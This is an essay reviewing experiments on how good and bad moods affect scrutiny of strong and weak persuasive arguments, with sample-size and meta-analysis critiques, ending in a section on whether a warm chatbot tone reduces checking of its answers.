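Alice Isen's idea came from research on helping, gambling and other tasks. Handley and Lassiter (2002), in *Mood and Information Processing*, summarise several of the experiments. In one by Isen and Simmonds, happy people helped more than a control group when the task involved uplifting material, but less when it involved material likely to lower their mood. In others, happy people kept going longer than controls at an interesting task, but did so at a boring one only if they knew they had to finish it.

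Happy people also took more risks than controls when bets were hypothetical, but fewer when the bets were real. Isen and Patrick thought happy people had more to lose, because losing a real bet would also spoil their good mood.

Happy people sometimes do more than a task requires. Isen and colleagues asked medical students which of six patients was most likely to have lung cancer. Happy students found the answer sooner than controls, and more often went on to diagnose the other patients and recommend treatments.

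The idea explains why the quality of the arguments for a higher student fee had so little influence on happy students. It also explains why quality had more influence when they were told to evaluate the arguments, since happy people will do unpleasant work if they think it has to be done.

Two other results are harder to explain by mood maintenance. Given unlimited time, happy readers chose to spend longer than readers in a neutral mood on messages they were inclined to oppose. And argument strength affected students surveyed on sunny days once they were reminded of the weather, although the reminder gave them no less reason to protect their mood.

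### The hedonic contingency view

Before the 1990s, researchers generally assumed that sad people had the most reason to manage their moods. Robert Cialdini and colleagues, for example, argued that sad people help others partly to feel better. Wegener and Petty (1994), in *Mood Management Across Affective States*, argued that happy people manage their moods more selectively. Their theory is called the hedonic contingency view because it concerns how much feeling good depends on what a person chooses to do.

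According to the mood-maintenance explanation, almost anything a sad person does is likely to make her feel better, so she has little need to choose carefully. Most activities would make a happy person feel worse than she does now, and only a few would maintain or improve her mood, so choosing carefully helps her more often. Over time, people learn to check, when they are already happy, how an activity will make them feel.

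Happy people should therefore read an uplifting message more carefully than others do and a depressing one less carefully, while sad people should pay about the same attention to both. Isen's proposal already implied that happy people would put effort into pleasant tasks. The newer theory adds a reason why a task's pleasantness should affect their effort more than it affects sad people's.

The theory allows for motives other than staying in a good mood, as Wegener and colleagues accepted. Lisa Aspinwall later proposed that happy people avoid unpleasant information unless it helps them with another goal. Her version fits the evidence better but is harder to test, because researchers can always suppose that a happy person who reads bad news carefully has some other goal.

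### The 1995 experiments

Wegener, Petty and Smith (1995) tested the theory in two experiments. In the first, they compared happy readers with readers in a neutral mood, using a message that did not threaten a good mood. The happy readers scrutinised it more. This is the clearest contradiction of the view that a good mood always reduces scrutiny, because the comparison is with a neutral mood rather than a bad one.

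In the second experiment, happy and sad students read about a plan for students to work part-time for their university. In the uplifting version, the work was optional and earned students lower tuition fees. In the depressing version, students who didn't work had to pay the higher fees charged to people from outside the state. Each version came with either strong or weak arguments for the plan, which were the same in both versions.

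Happy students distinguished more between strong and weak arguments when the plan was uplifting than when it was depressing. Sad students distinguished between them in both cases. Happy students therefore scrutinised the uplifting message more than sad students did, and the depressing message less.

The two versions sensibly used the same arguments, but they differed in more than pleasantness. One plan was voluntary and the other compulsory. A cover page also told students that the uplifting essay "makes people feel HAPPY if they think carefully" about it, or that the depressing one makes them feel SAD. Schwarz and Clore objected that happy students might have read the uplifting essay carefully only because the researchers had promised it would make them happy.

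Even so, the experiments pointed to a gap in the earlier evidence. As Handley and Lassiter note, students in earlier research had mostly considered proposals they were likely to dislike, such as higher fees or compulsory exams. Bohner and colleagues' request for a donation may also have been unwelcome. If researchers rarely test anything else, they cannot tell whether a good mood reduces scrutiny of all messages or only of unwelcome ones.

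Later studies do not all agree. Gasper and Spencer cite several in which positive feelings increased scrutiny when the message was positive or its source likeable. In Ziegler and Diehl's experiment, however, happy students scrutinised the arguments for a tunnel more when the planner was dishonest or had little public support. On the hedonic contingency view, they should have scrutinised them less, because those facts should have made the message less pleasant to read. The result was only just significant, so it is weak evidence against that view.

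### The same essays with and without a forewarning

Handley and Lassiter repeated the second 1995 experiment with the original essays and 346 students at Ohio University. To test Schwarz and Clore's objection, they gave half the students the original cover page and titles, which told them how the essay would make them feel. The others got no cover page and a neutral title, "Students Learn of Tuition Plan".

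Before the essay, students read either a cheerful article about two couples reunited at a friendly restaurant or a sad one about a natural disaster in Cameroon. On a 15-point scale, their moods averaged 13.0 after the cheerful article and 3.4 after the sad one, a much wider gap than in the student-fee experiments.

The table shows how much more favourable students were after strong arguments than after weak ones. Approval is on a 9-point scale. The thought score is the number of positive thoughts minus the number of negative ones, divided by the total number of thoughts listed, so it runs from −1 to 1.

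| Mood and essay | Approval, forewarned | Approval, not forewarned | Thoughts, forewarned | Thoughts, not forewarned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy, uplifting | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| Happy, depressing | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Sad, uplifting | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Sad, depressing | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.52 | −0.07 |

The forewarned students received the same essays and cover pages as the 1995 students. Their approval ratings give the hedonic contingency view little support. Happy students discriminated more when the essay was uplifting, but the difference was not significant. They also discriminated slightly less than sad students on the uplifting essay, whereas the happy students in 1995 had discriminated more.

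The thoughts the students listed fit the theory better. Argument strength strongly affected happy students' thoughts about the uplifting essay but had almost no effect on their thoughts about the depressing one. It affected sad students' thoughts about both essays.

Schwarz and Clore's objection, that the forewarning made happy students read the uplifting essay carefully, does not seem to hold. Without the forewarning, happy students still distinguished strong from weak arguments by 2.4 points on the uplifting essay and only 0.7 on the depressing one, a significant difference.

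But sad students who got no forewarning showed much the same pattern. Averaged over students with and without forewarning, happy students discriminated by 2.3 points on the uplifting essay and 1.0 on the depressing one, and sad students by 2.1 and 1.1. Mood made no statistically significant difference to discrimination, even though the two groups' moods were far apart.

The experiment was not precise enough to show that mood had no effect. The drop in discrimination from the uplifting to the depressing essay was about 0.3 points larger among happy students than among sad ones. The 95% confidence interval for this difference, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from roughly −1.2 to 1.8. Handley and Lassiter also report a significant result from a test of their full set of predictions, but that test has the same weakness as Soldat's main test.

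The clearest result is that students paid more attention to argument strength when the plan was attractive. Across all students, the gap in approval between strong and weak arguments was 2.2 points for the uplifting essay and 1.1 for the depressing one. Perhaps students who dislike a compulsory plan reject it whatever its supporters say, while those offered a choice consider whether to take it. Handley and Lassiter had no neutral-mood group in this experiment, so they could not check whether mood contributed to this difference.

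They suggest instead that happy people try to stay happy and sad people try to feel better, so both prefer pleasant material. A warning that an essay will be depressing may then make sad readers more willing to think about it, because it does not sound so bad compared with how they already feel. Sad students who got the warning did expect the essay to be a little less unpleasant than happy students did (3.8 against 3.2 out of 9).

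This could explain why sad people in earlier experiments had scrutinised unwelcome messages, since hearing that the topic was higher fees or compulsory exams would have warned them. But almost any message could count as a warning on this account. Kuykendall and Keating gave no obvious warning in their experiment on exams, so Handley and Lassiter propose that the first argument served as one. The depressing tuition essay, however, also opened with a paragraph presenting the plan as a burden. If a first argument can forewarn readers, that paragraph should have done so too, and the sad students with no cover page should have read carefully.

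In another experiment, Handley and Lassiter used film scenes instead of arguments. They showed 124 men in a happy, neutral or sad mood either a funny scene or a fairly dull one from *Young Frankenstein*. The men pressed a button whenever they thought one meaningful event had ended and another had begun. In earlier research, people who divided a scene more finely usually remembered it better.

| Average number of presses | Dull scene | Funny scene |
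|---|---|---|
| Happy | 10.4 | 16.5 |
| Neutral | 14.7 | 15.1 |
| Sad | 8.3 | 15.8 |

Happy men seem to have paid less attention to the dull scene than men in a neutral mood did, but no more attention to the funny one. This evidence is tentative because the overall interaction between mood and scene was not significant. It also supports only half of the hedonic contingency view. Evidence for the other half, that happy people scrutinise pleasant material more than people in a neutral mood do, still comes mainly from the first of the 1995 experiments.

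### A good mood as a resource for facing bad news

Some psychologists think a good mood can help people deal with unpleasant information, because happy people can more easily tolerate losing some pleasure. According to this mood-as-resource view, they still care about how they feel, but will accept feeling worse for a while to learn something useful about themselves.

Raghunathan and Trope tested the idea in 2002 with a message about the effects of caffeine. A good mood made the message about caffeine's harms more persuasive to people who consumed caffeine, but not to others. According to *Replication of Raghunathan & Trope (2002, JPSP, Study 2)* by Harris, Harris and Miles (2022), heavy consumers in the second study who were in a good mood recalled more of the bad news about caffeine, while those in a bad mood recalled more of the good news.

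Greater agreement and better memory for bad news do not show that happy people weighed the arguments. Das and Fennis (2008) tested whether they did by varying argument strength. They gave 121 students a personality test that supposedly measured their risk of repetitive strain injury, then told each one that the risk was quite high or quite low. The students read about the injury's effects, such as chronic pain in the arms and hands, and then recalled either three good or three bad events from their own lives. Finally, they read either five strong or five weak arguments for a prevention course.

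One strong argument was that research had shown that knowing how to prevent the injury improved people's well-being. A weak one was that the institute would not be selling the course unless it worked.

Only the happy students who thought they were at high risk distinguished between strong and weak arguments, both in their attitudes to the course and in the thoughts they listed. The interaction between mood, risk and argument strength was narrowly significant for both measures. With about 15 students per group, the size of the effect is uncertain.

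The result is hard to explain with a simple version of mood maintenance, since learning that one is likely to be injured is unpleasant. But the arguments were for a course that promised to reduce the danger, so a student just told she was at high risk might have welcomed them, in which case the hedonic contingency view could also explain the result. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to measure scrutiny of the bad news itself, but that text was the same for everyone.

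Argument strength had no detectable effect on the students in a bad mood, even when they thought they were at risk, whereas unhappy students in the fee experiments had responded strongly to it. Handley and Lassiter's sad readers also ignored the strength of arguments for a depressing plan when nobody had warned them about it. Neither result easily fits the safe-environment explanation, which implies that sad people should be careful whether or not someone warns them.

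The strong and weak arguments may also have been too similar. Students rated the strong ones only slightly higher (4.3 against 3.7 out of 7), so any difference in how readers responded to the two would have been hard to detect in such small groups.

In a second experiment, Das and Fennis had 32 smokers read about the dangers of smoking and then decide whether strings of letters were real words. Smokers in a good mood recognised threatening words such as "death" and "lung cancer" an average of 73 milliseconds faster than those in a bad mood, but were no faster on neutral words. Recognising a word quickly may help someone notice a threat, but it doesn't show that they weigh arguments about it more carefully.

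### Three explanations in one experiment

An experiment published in 2012 compared the hedonic contingency and mood-as-resource explanations with the simpler idea that happy people lack motivation. Happy or sad participants read strong, moderate or weak arguments. The researchers also varied how involved participants were in the issue and whether the message supported something they already favoured.

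Argument strength affected sad people more than happy people, as the lack-of-motivation explanation predicts. It also mattered more when people already favoured what the message supported. But these two separate effects are not enough to support the hedonic contingency view, which predicts that agreeing with the message should increase the effect of argument strength more for happy people than for sad people.

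The second effect resembles Handley and Lassiter's earlier finding that argument strength mattered more to both happy and sad students when the tuition plan was attractive. Both experiments suggest that researchers should compare how happy people and others respond to the same pleasant messages. Otherwise, a finding that happy people distinguish more between strong and weak arguments when a message is pleasant could reflect a tendency everyone shares.

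The 2012 experiment also found that argument strength was the best predictor of persuasion. Good arguments can therefore have a large effect even if happy people rely on them less than sad people do. The meta-analysis of these experiments addresses how large the mood effect is on average and whether pleasant messages reverse it.

### What people ask themselves while they read

Some theories allow for both results because they hold that a good mood has no fixed effect on thinking. Leonard Martin and colleagues (1993) argued that the effect depends on the question people use their mood to answer. In their bird-listing experiment, people in a good mood stopped sooner when the question was whether they had done enough, and worked longer when it was whether they were enjoying the task.

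A student listening to arguments for a fee rise probably asks herself whether she has heard enough to give an opinion. If she is happy, she may conclude too early that she has. A pleasant essay about lower tuition fees is more likely to make her ask whether she is enjoying it, and then a good mood is a reason to keep thinking. This would explain both the fee experiments and the 1995 result without assuming that happy people are protecting their mood, and it is consistent with the weather survey.

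Happy readers' longer reading times are harder to interpret. Readers with unlimited time might have asked themselves whether they had understood the message or whether they were still interested in it. The theory predicts that happy people would read for less time if they asked the first question and for longer if they asked the second. Only the second prediction fits the results, but nobody recorded which question readers asked. A good test would be to tell some readers to stop when they had enough information and others to stop when they no longer enjoyed the message, and then measure how well each group distinguished strong arguments from weak ones.

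### Mood as approval of one's own thinking

Jeffrey Huntsinger, Gerald Clore and colleagues have proposed that a good mood encourages whatever way of thinking is already active, while a bad mood discourages it. Gasper and Spencer call this the affect-as-cognitive-feedback account. On this view, a happy person who is relying on a first impression will trust it, and one who is already examining details will keep examining them.

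The clearest evidence comes from outside persuasion research. Happy people usually attend more than sad people to the overall shape of a figure and less to its parts. In 2010, Huntsinger, Clore and Yoav Bar-Anan reversed this pattern by first preparing people to focus on parts. Happy people then focused on the parts more than sad people did. This should not have happened if happy people simply preferred the big picture or thought less carefully in general.

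The account explains an odd result from Bless, Mackie and Schwarz. People made happy after they had rated the arguments discriminated more between strong and weak ones than unhappy people did. They had already judged the arguments, and a good mood would have made them more confident in that judgement. Happy people who had only counted the arguments had no such judgement to rely on, and did not discriminate.

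It could also explain both parts of Das and Fennis's result. Learning that they were at risk may have started students thinking about the prevention course, and a good mood then encouraged that thinking while a bad mood discouraged it. Happy readers who got unlimited time may likewise have taken the offer as a reason to read carefully, and then continued for longer than neutral readers did.

The fee experiments fit less well. When the researchers told students to evaluate the arguments, argument strength made less difference to the fees recommended by happy students than to those recommended by unhappy ones, though the figures are noisy. It should have made more difference, because careful thought should have been the active way of thinking, and happy students should have relied on it more.

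The weather survey raises a similar problem. If students normally weigh arguments about exams, as its results suggest, sunshine should have made them more likely to do so. To explain why it made them less likely to, one would have to assume that students usually start with a quick impression and that mentioning the weather made them more careful for some other reason.

To test this account convincingly in persuasion, researchers would have to make either careful or quick thinking active beforehand, then change people's moods and present strong or weak arguments. If they instead infer from the result which way of thinking was active, the account can explain almost any result.

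### Certainty and different kinds of good feeling

Happiness differs from sadness in certainty as well as pleasantness. Larissa Tiedens and Susan Linton (2001) argued that certainty affects scrutiny more than pleasantness does, because people who feel sure about what is happening have less reason to look closely at new information.

In experiments comparing emotions associated with certainty and uncertainty, people relied less on the quality of a message when they felt angry, content, or sad in a way associated with certainty. They relied on it more when they felt worried, surprised, or sad and uncertain. The role of certainty explains why anger, though unpleasant, can affect thinking in the same way as happiness. The findings also suggest that results for sad people may vary because researchers have induced different kinds of sadness.

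Certainty does not easily explain the 1995 experiment. Happy students were presumably just as certain before reading the uplifting essay as before reading the depressing one, yet argument strength mattered more to them when the essay was uplifting. The unpleasant plan in the depressing essay may have changed how certain they felt, but to test this, researchers would need to measure certainty while people read, as well as before.

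Griskevicius, Shiota and Neufeld, in *Influence of Different Positive Emotions on Persuasion Processing* (2010), compared six kinds of positive emotion. They expected these to affect thinking in different ways, with awe, for instance, making people take in new information and caring for a child making them watchful. They asked 398 students to describe either an experience that would bring back one of the emotions or the last time they did their laundry. The students then read either nine strong or nine weak arguments for compulsory comprehensive exams.

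| Emotion | Experience students described | Agreement with weak arguments, compared with the laundry group | Strong arguments clearly more persuasive than weak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement | A joke or funny event | Higher (p = 0.018) | No |
| Anticipatory enthusiasm | Looking forward to something good | Higher, borderline (p = 0.055) | No |
| Attachment love | Someone taking care of them | Higher, borderline (p = 0.062) | No |
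| Contentment | Feeling full after a delicious meal | No reliable difference (p = 0.23) | No |
| Awe | Seeing a great view for the first time | Lower (p = 0.034) | Yes |
| Nurturant love | Taking care of a person or animal | Lower (p = 0.032) | Yes |

Strong arguments were also clearly more persuasive than weak ones in the laundry group. The emotions had no detectable effect on how persuasive the strong arguments were, so their effects on the weak arguments are a reasonable guide to how well people told strong arguments from weak ones. The individual comparisons provide fairly weak evidence, but the overall interaction between emotion and argument strength was significant (p = 0.01).

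Researchers usually put people in a good mood with a funny film, a small gift or a happy memory. Griskevicius and colleagues point out that these methods are likely to produce amusement, enthusiasm or attachment love, the three emotions that made weak arguments more persuasive. The usual finding that good moods reduce scrutiny may therefore apply to common kinds of happiness but not to every pleasant state.

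The result for awe is hard to reconcile with the hedonic contingency view. When the researchers pretested the writing tasks on other students, those who described a great view rated their happiness at 5.1 out of 6, while those who described something funny rated it at 4.2. Students who felt awe therefore had at least as good a mood to protect as those who felt amused, yet they still distinguished between strong and weak arguments on an unwelcome topic, compulsory exams.

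Neither certainty nor differences between kinds of positive emotion can explain why happy students in 1995 responded differently to two versions of the same plan. Researchers would have to vary both the emotion and the message to find out whether pleasant messages matter more to people feeling some kinds of happiness than others.

In a second experiment, Griskevicius and colleagues tested whether certainty could explain the differences between emotions. They gave each of 337 students a short story that produced awe, nurturant love, amusement or enthusiasm, or one about laundry. In the awe story, readers imagined looking out over Paris from the Eiffel Tower. The students then read weak arguments for harsher grading in an essay attributed to a Harvard professor.

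Enthusiasm again increased agreement, as did amusement, though only marginally. Awe and nurturant love were again associated with less favourable attitudes. This experiment had no version with strong arguments, so the emotions may have shifted agreement regardless of argument quality. The evidence that they affected scrutiny therefore comes from the first experiment.

The students' ratings of certainty did not explain the pattern. They rated the scenes that produced awe and nurturant love as less certain than the laundry scene, which fits Tiedens and Linton's theory. But they also rated the amusing scene as less certain, and amusement had increased agreement with weak arguments. This counts against certainty as the only cause, though the students rated the imagined scenes, not how certain they felt when they read the essay.

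## Sample sizes, replications and the meta-analysis

In their early review, Schwarz and colleagues called the effect of mood on responses to strong and weak arguments "a robust and reliably replicable finding". They had some grounds for this, since five reports after the first student-fee experiment had found the same pattern across several topics and several ways of changing people's mood. But many of the experiments were small, and published accounts often give separate results for each mood without a test of whether the results differed between moods.

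Later tests have had mixed results. *Mood State, Issue Involvement, and Argument Strength on Responses to Persuasive Appeals* (Moore, Sinclair and Lovsin, 2007) found the usual pattern. But *Negative Affect as a Danger Signal* (Hughes, 2006) found that readers in a bad mood were worse than neutral readers at telling strong arguments from weak ones. The table compares these two experiments with the main earlier ones. A cell is one combination of conditions, such as happy students who heard weak arguments and thought the study was about language.

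| Experiment | People | People per cell | Moods compared | Was the interaction between mood and argument strength significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone booth (1988) | 52 | 13 | Good, ordinary | No |
| Student fees, Experiment 1 (1990) | 87 | About 10 | Good, bad | Review gives no test |
| Student fees, Experiment 2 (1990) | 75 | About 9 | Good, bad | Review gives no test |
| Donation request (1992) | 64 | 8 | Good, bad | With the short list, yes for whether people gave, no for how much |
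| Handley and Lassiter (2002) | 346 | About 22 | Good, bad | No |
| Hughes (2006) | 183 | 27 to 34 | Neutral, bad | Yes for rated argument strength, in an analysis chosen afterwards |
| Moore and colleagues (2007) | 144 | 18 | Good, bad | Abstract gives each mood separately |
| Das and Fennis (2008) | 121 | About 15 | Good, bad | Only in combination with risk, and narrowly |
| Griskevicius and colleagues (2010) | 398 | About 28 | Six positive emotions, neutral | Yes, across all the emotions |
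| Ziegler and Diehl | 137 | About 9 | Good, bad | No |

Sinclair and colleagues' weather survey also produced a significant interaction. The result from Griskevicius and colleagues is the strongest in the table, but amusement and awe had opposite effects on agreement with weak arguments, and both contributed to the interaction, so it is not a simple comparison of happy and neutral people.

### Comparing two moods

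Researchers often report that argument strength had a significant effect on sad people and no significant effect on happy people. This does not show that the effect differed between the two groups, because two nearly equal results can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

If each cell contains 10 people and individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points on a nine-point scale, the mean scores for strong and weak arguments within one mood must differ by about 1.75 points to reach significance at the 5% level. A difference of 1.9 points among sad people would then be significant and a difference of 1.6 points among happy people would not, although the moods differ by only 0.3 points.

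The same mistake can produce the classic pattern when mood has no effect. If both groups truly discriminate by 1.75 points, each has about an even chance of giving a significant result. In about a quarter of such experiments, the sad group's result will be significant and the happy group's will not.

The right test compares the two discriminations directly. It is harder to pass because it combines the errors of four averages instead of two.

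### An illustrative power calculation

The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. With the same invented figures, the average for each cell has a standard error of 2/√10. The comparison between moods uses four such averages, and their squared errors add up:

Standard error = √(4 × 2²/10) = 2 × 2/√10 ≈ 1.26 points

To be significant, the observed difference between the moods must be almost twice this, or about 2.5 points. The difference in the first student-fee experiment was 2.5 points. Unhappy students' approval was 2.4 points higher after strong arguments than after weak ones, while happy students' approval was 0.1 points lower. If 2.5 points were the true difference, random error would push the observed difference below the threshold about half the time.

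A smaller effect would be much harder to find. The next table extends the calculation to larger groups and to a true difference half as big.

| People per cell | Standard error | Chance of detecting a true difference of 2.5 | Chance of detecting a true difference of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.26 | 51% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.89 | 80% | 29% |
| 40 | 0.63 | 98% | 51% |
| 80 | 0.45 | More than 99% | 80% |

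The standard deviation of 2 is a reasonable assumption. In Hughes's experiment, attitudes had a standard deviation of 1.7 on a seven-point scale, which would be about 2.3 on a nine-point scale.

Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 10 people per cell, only observed differences of about 2.5 points or more are significant. If the true difference is 1.25 points, every significant result in the right direction will be at least about twice the true difference. A researcher who plans a replication around the published figure will recruit too few people.

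If five experiments each had a 50% chance of detecting the effect, all five would succeed only about 3% of the time. When nearly every published experiment succeeds despite low power, the likely reasons include unpublished failures and analyses that researchers chose after seeing the data. But the five reports in the early review don't prove that this happened. Some may have used larger groups, the true effect may be bigger than 2.5 points, and some may not have found a significant interaction.

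Some of the experiments in the first table have more power than their cell sizes suggest, because researchers can combine cells that differ only in a third condition when they compare the moods overall. Moore and colleagues, for example, had 18 students per cell but 36 for each combination of mood and argument strength. Combining cells doesn't help the first student-fee experiment much, because the classic result comes only from students who thought the study was about language.

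### The larger and later experiments

Handley and Lassiter's experiment with essays on tuition fees is the largest comparison of happy and sad people in the table, and it gives the least support to the usual finding. The depressing essay is the fairer test because most earlier researchers also used unwelcome proposals. About 43 students read it in each combination of mood and argument strength. Sad students discriminated between strong and weak arguments by only 0.1 points more than happy students did (95% confidence interval roughly −1.0 to 1.2, calculated from the published results). This is hard to reconcile with a difference of 2.5 points, but a difference of 1 point remains possible.

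Half of these students got no warning that the essay was depressing, and the sad students among them largely ignored argument strength. Among the warned students, sad students discriminated between strong and weak arguments by 0.6 points more than happy students did. The interval for the warned students runs from about −0.9 to 2.1, which is consistent with a substantial effect of mood but not with one as large as in the fee experiment.

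Moore and colleagues got a result much closer to the original. In what seemed to be a separate study, they put 144 psychology students in a happy or sad mood. They also made the issue more or less important to the students. Strong and weak arguments persuaded happy students equally, while only strong arguments persuaded sad ones. The importance of the issue made no difference to attitudes.

Sad students who cared about the issue listed thoughts that suggested careful attention to the arguments, while those who did not care listed thoughts that matched their mood. Sadness alone may therefore not be enough to make people examine an argument. Happy students' thoughts showed modest attention to the content. The experiment supports the usual finding on attitudes, but it was not fully independent of the earlier research, because Robert Sinclair had also led the weather survey.

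An advertising experiment by Chang complicates the contrast between happy and sad people. For a product that people take seriously, those in a negative state preferred advertisements with strong arguments to ones with weak arguments, and a pleasant or unpleasant cue in the advertisement made no difference to them. Those in a positive state responded to the cue only when the arguments were weak. This suggests that they noticed the arguments, since otherwise the cue should have mattered equally when the arguments were strong. Chang also predicted an effect of mood for a less involving product, but it did not appear.

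### Hughes's result for neutral readers

Hughes set out to extend the fee experiments by comparing two ways of putting people in a bad mood. About a week before the experiment, 183 undergraduates at Michigan State University gave their opinion on a compulsory statistics course. In the laboratory, some read 50 neutral statements on a screen and others read 50 negative ones. A third group read the neutral statements while pictures paired with words, such as a car crash with "death", appeared at the edge of the screen for 90 milliseconds.

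Participants then read strong or weak arguments for the course. Hughes expected both kinds of bad mood to make readers more sensitive to argument strength, and the hidden pictures to have the larger effect. The table shows how much higher scores on seven-point scales were after strong arguments than after weak ones.

| What students saw | Rated strength of the arguments | Change in attitude to the course |
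|---|---|---|
| Neutral statements | 1.04 | 0.48 |
| Negative statements | −0.15 | 0.29 |
| Neutral statements with hidden negative pictures | 0.18 | 0.41 |

Neutral readers rated the strong arguments as clearly stronger, while the other two groups rated both versions about the same. Hughes found this interaction only after the predicted model had failed and the two negative groups had been combined. Combining them is questionable, because students who saw the hidden pictures reported feeling no worse than neutral students. Hughes replies that people may be unable to report a feeling whose cause they have not noticed. However, the result holds without combining the groups. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the difference in discrimination between the negative-statement and neutral groups is 1.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 2.1.

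Strong arguments changed neutral readers' attitudes by 0.48 points more than weak ones did, and changed those of the combined negative groups by 0.35 points more. These figures differ by only 0.13 points, with an interval of roughly −1.0 to 1.3. Mood therefore seems to have affected ratings of the arguments with no clear effect on attitudes, whereas in the fee experiments it affected attitudes but not ratings.

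Hughes gives no direct evidence about good moods, since none of the students were put in one. But the experiment counts against the claim that a bad mood generally makes people more careful than usual. The fee experiments could not test that claim because they had no neutral listeners. Kuykendall and Keating's 1990 experiment, as Hughes describes it, included happy, neutral and unhappy people. Strong arguments produced more favourable attitudes than weak ones among the neutral and unhappy people, but not among the happy people. Together, the two experiments suggest that happy people's failure to distinguish strong arguments from weak ones is the more unusual response, and that a bad mood makes people little more careful than usual.

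### Pooling the results

Craig Hullett combined research on this subject in a 2005 meta-analysis, *The Impact of Mood on Persuasion*. Pooling many small experiments reduces noise because their random errors partly cancel out. If two experiments each have a standard error of 1.26 points, the standard error of their average is about 0.89. But pooling cannot make up for results that researchers never published, and it gives a misleading average if it combines experiments on different questions.

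To measure scrutiny, a meta-analysis has to average the difference between moods in how well people discriminate between strong and weak arguments, not the effect of mood on agreement. It also has to separate studies that compare happy people with sad people from those that compare them with neutral people. If a bad mood sometimes weakens discrimination, as in Hughes's ratings, comparing happy people with sad ones will understate the effect of happiness.

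Pleasant messages may make everyone, happy or not, distinguish more sharply between strong and weak arguments. A meta-analyst therefore needs experiments that compare happy people with others on both pleasant and unpleasant messages, but few exist.

More recent meta-analyses deal with related questions. Walter, Tukachinsky and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Analysis of Anger and Persuasion*, combined 55 studies with 6,805 participants, but findings about anger don't reliably apply to happiness, even where the two have similar effects. The meta-analysis of positive emotions that Lautenbach cites covers working memory and related abilities, and a person with good working memory may still not bother to examine an argument.

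Since 2015, nobody appears to have run a preregistered or large direct replication of the design that crosses mood with argument strength, although a less visible one may exist. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their planned analysis before they collect data, would be especially useful here because so many results depend on which groups researchers compare. Harris and colleagues' 2022 replication concerns memory for good and bad news about caffeine, so it does not test this design.

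Researchers have nevertheless continued to build on the effect. *Message Sidedness in Health Claims*, published in 2021, assumes that people in a positive mood tend to rely on simple rules while those in a negative mood think systematically. It bases its hypotheses about one-sided and two-sided advertising on this assumption, but doing so does not test the assumption.

### Strong and weak compared with what

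Even a large replication could give a result that holds only for the arguments it used. Hughes points out that pretests show that people see a difference between strong and weak arguments, but don't show what the difference is. Relying on pretests alone also makes the explanation somewhat circular, because careful readers are then defined as the people who notice whatever the pretest group noticed.

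The exam messages that Kuykendall and Keating used illustrate the problem. The strong arguments cited statistics and studies, while the weak ones relied on opinions and anecdotes. The weak ones also had faulty logic, but a reader could quickly tell them from the strong ones by the type of evidence, without asking whether it supported the conclusion.

Hughes put statistics in the introduction to both versions and varied the logic instead. One strong argument was that graduates would need statistics to advance in their careers. A weak one was that numerical skills matter more than drunken behaviour on campus, which may be true but doesn't justify making everyone take a course. Hughes suggests that readers in a bad mood think carefully enough to notice missing statistics but not faulty logic, whereas neutral readers notice both. This could reconcile the two experiments, but Hughes proposed it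 after seeing the results. Because Kuykendall and Keating varied both kinds of flaw together and Hughes varied only the logic, neither experiment shows how readers in each mood respond to missing statistics alone.

The gap in quality between the strong and weak arguments also varies across experiments. Students in the first fee experiment rated the strong arguments 2.5 points above the weak ones on a nine-point scale. In Das and Fennis's experiment, the gap was 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Argument discrimination will tend to be smaller with Das and Fennis's materials even if people read equally carefully, so raw discrimination scores from different experiments are not comparable measures of scrutiny.

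Several experiments also share materials. Kuykendall and Keating took their messages from a 1980 study by Petty, Harkins and Williams, and so did Sinclair and colleagues for the weather survey. The two student-fee experiments and the later one on mood while hearing and judging a message used the same fee messages. Repeating an experiment with the same arguments makes it more certain that the effect occurs with those arguments, but provides little evidence about other arguments. To generalise to persuasive messages in general, researchers would need to sample many topics and many kinds of flaw in the arguments, much as they sample many people.

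Most of these messages were also uniformly strong or uniformly weak, whereas ordinary arguments are often mixed. In four experiments on topics such as railway construction and health checks, *The paradox of argument strength* reports that adding clearly weak arguments to a strong one made it less persuasive. People seemed to average the arguments instead of adding them up. A happy reader might miss the weak argument and stay convinced, or might notice it and be less persuaded overall. Experiments with all-strong and all-weak messages cannot show whether a good mood makes people more likely to overlook a single bad argument in an otherwise sound case.

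## Do people check a warm chatbot's answers less?

The closest recent experiments on chatbots use right and wrong answers in place of strong and weak arguments. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe a similar idea in research on AI advice, where "appropriate reliance" means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. The counterpart of argument discrimination is then:

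Answer discrimination = share of right answers people agree with − share of wrong answers people agree with

If a warm tone makes people less careful, this gap should shrink.

Comparing right and wrong answers is only loosely like comparing strong and weak arguments. Strong and weak arguments support the same position, but right and wrong answers are different positions, and people may favour one before they read anything. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants were slightly more confident when the chatbot was wrong. They also asked follow-up questions less often (29% against 34%) and spent about eight seconds less on each question. This may be because the wrong answers matched their intuitions.

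A wrong answer can also come with good arguments. Careful readers can spot the flaws in a weak message, but a false answer with plausible wording and working links may have no visible flaw. Even a very careful reader will accept it unless she checks other sources or already knows it is wrong. However, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which AI advisers had trouble defending some incorrect positions coherently.

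Students opposed higher fees before they heard the arguments, so ignoring the arguments didn't lead them to agree. But someone who asks a chatbot a factual question usually has no position to defend, and will probably accept the answer if she doesn't check it. Less scrutiny should therefore raise agreement with wrong answers a lot. It may also raise agreement with right answers a little, because people who check a right answer sometimes reject it by mistake.

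### Six questions and a browser extension

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, ran the most direct test. They asked 199 people six factual questions with four options each and showed them a chatbot's answer to every question. For each person, the chatbot was right about three questions and wrong about the other three.

One question was which non-primate animals first showed that they recognised themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot said Asian elephants. The researchers wrote most of the questions themselves, looking for ones that real chatbots sometimes get wrong. They chose the most common misleading answer as the chatbot's mistake.

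Each participant used either a warm or a neutral chatbot throughout. To keep the content the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers. Every warm answer began with "Amazing question!", included emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Participants could also ask the chatbot more questions, and those replies were not fixed in advance.

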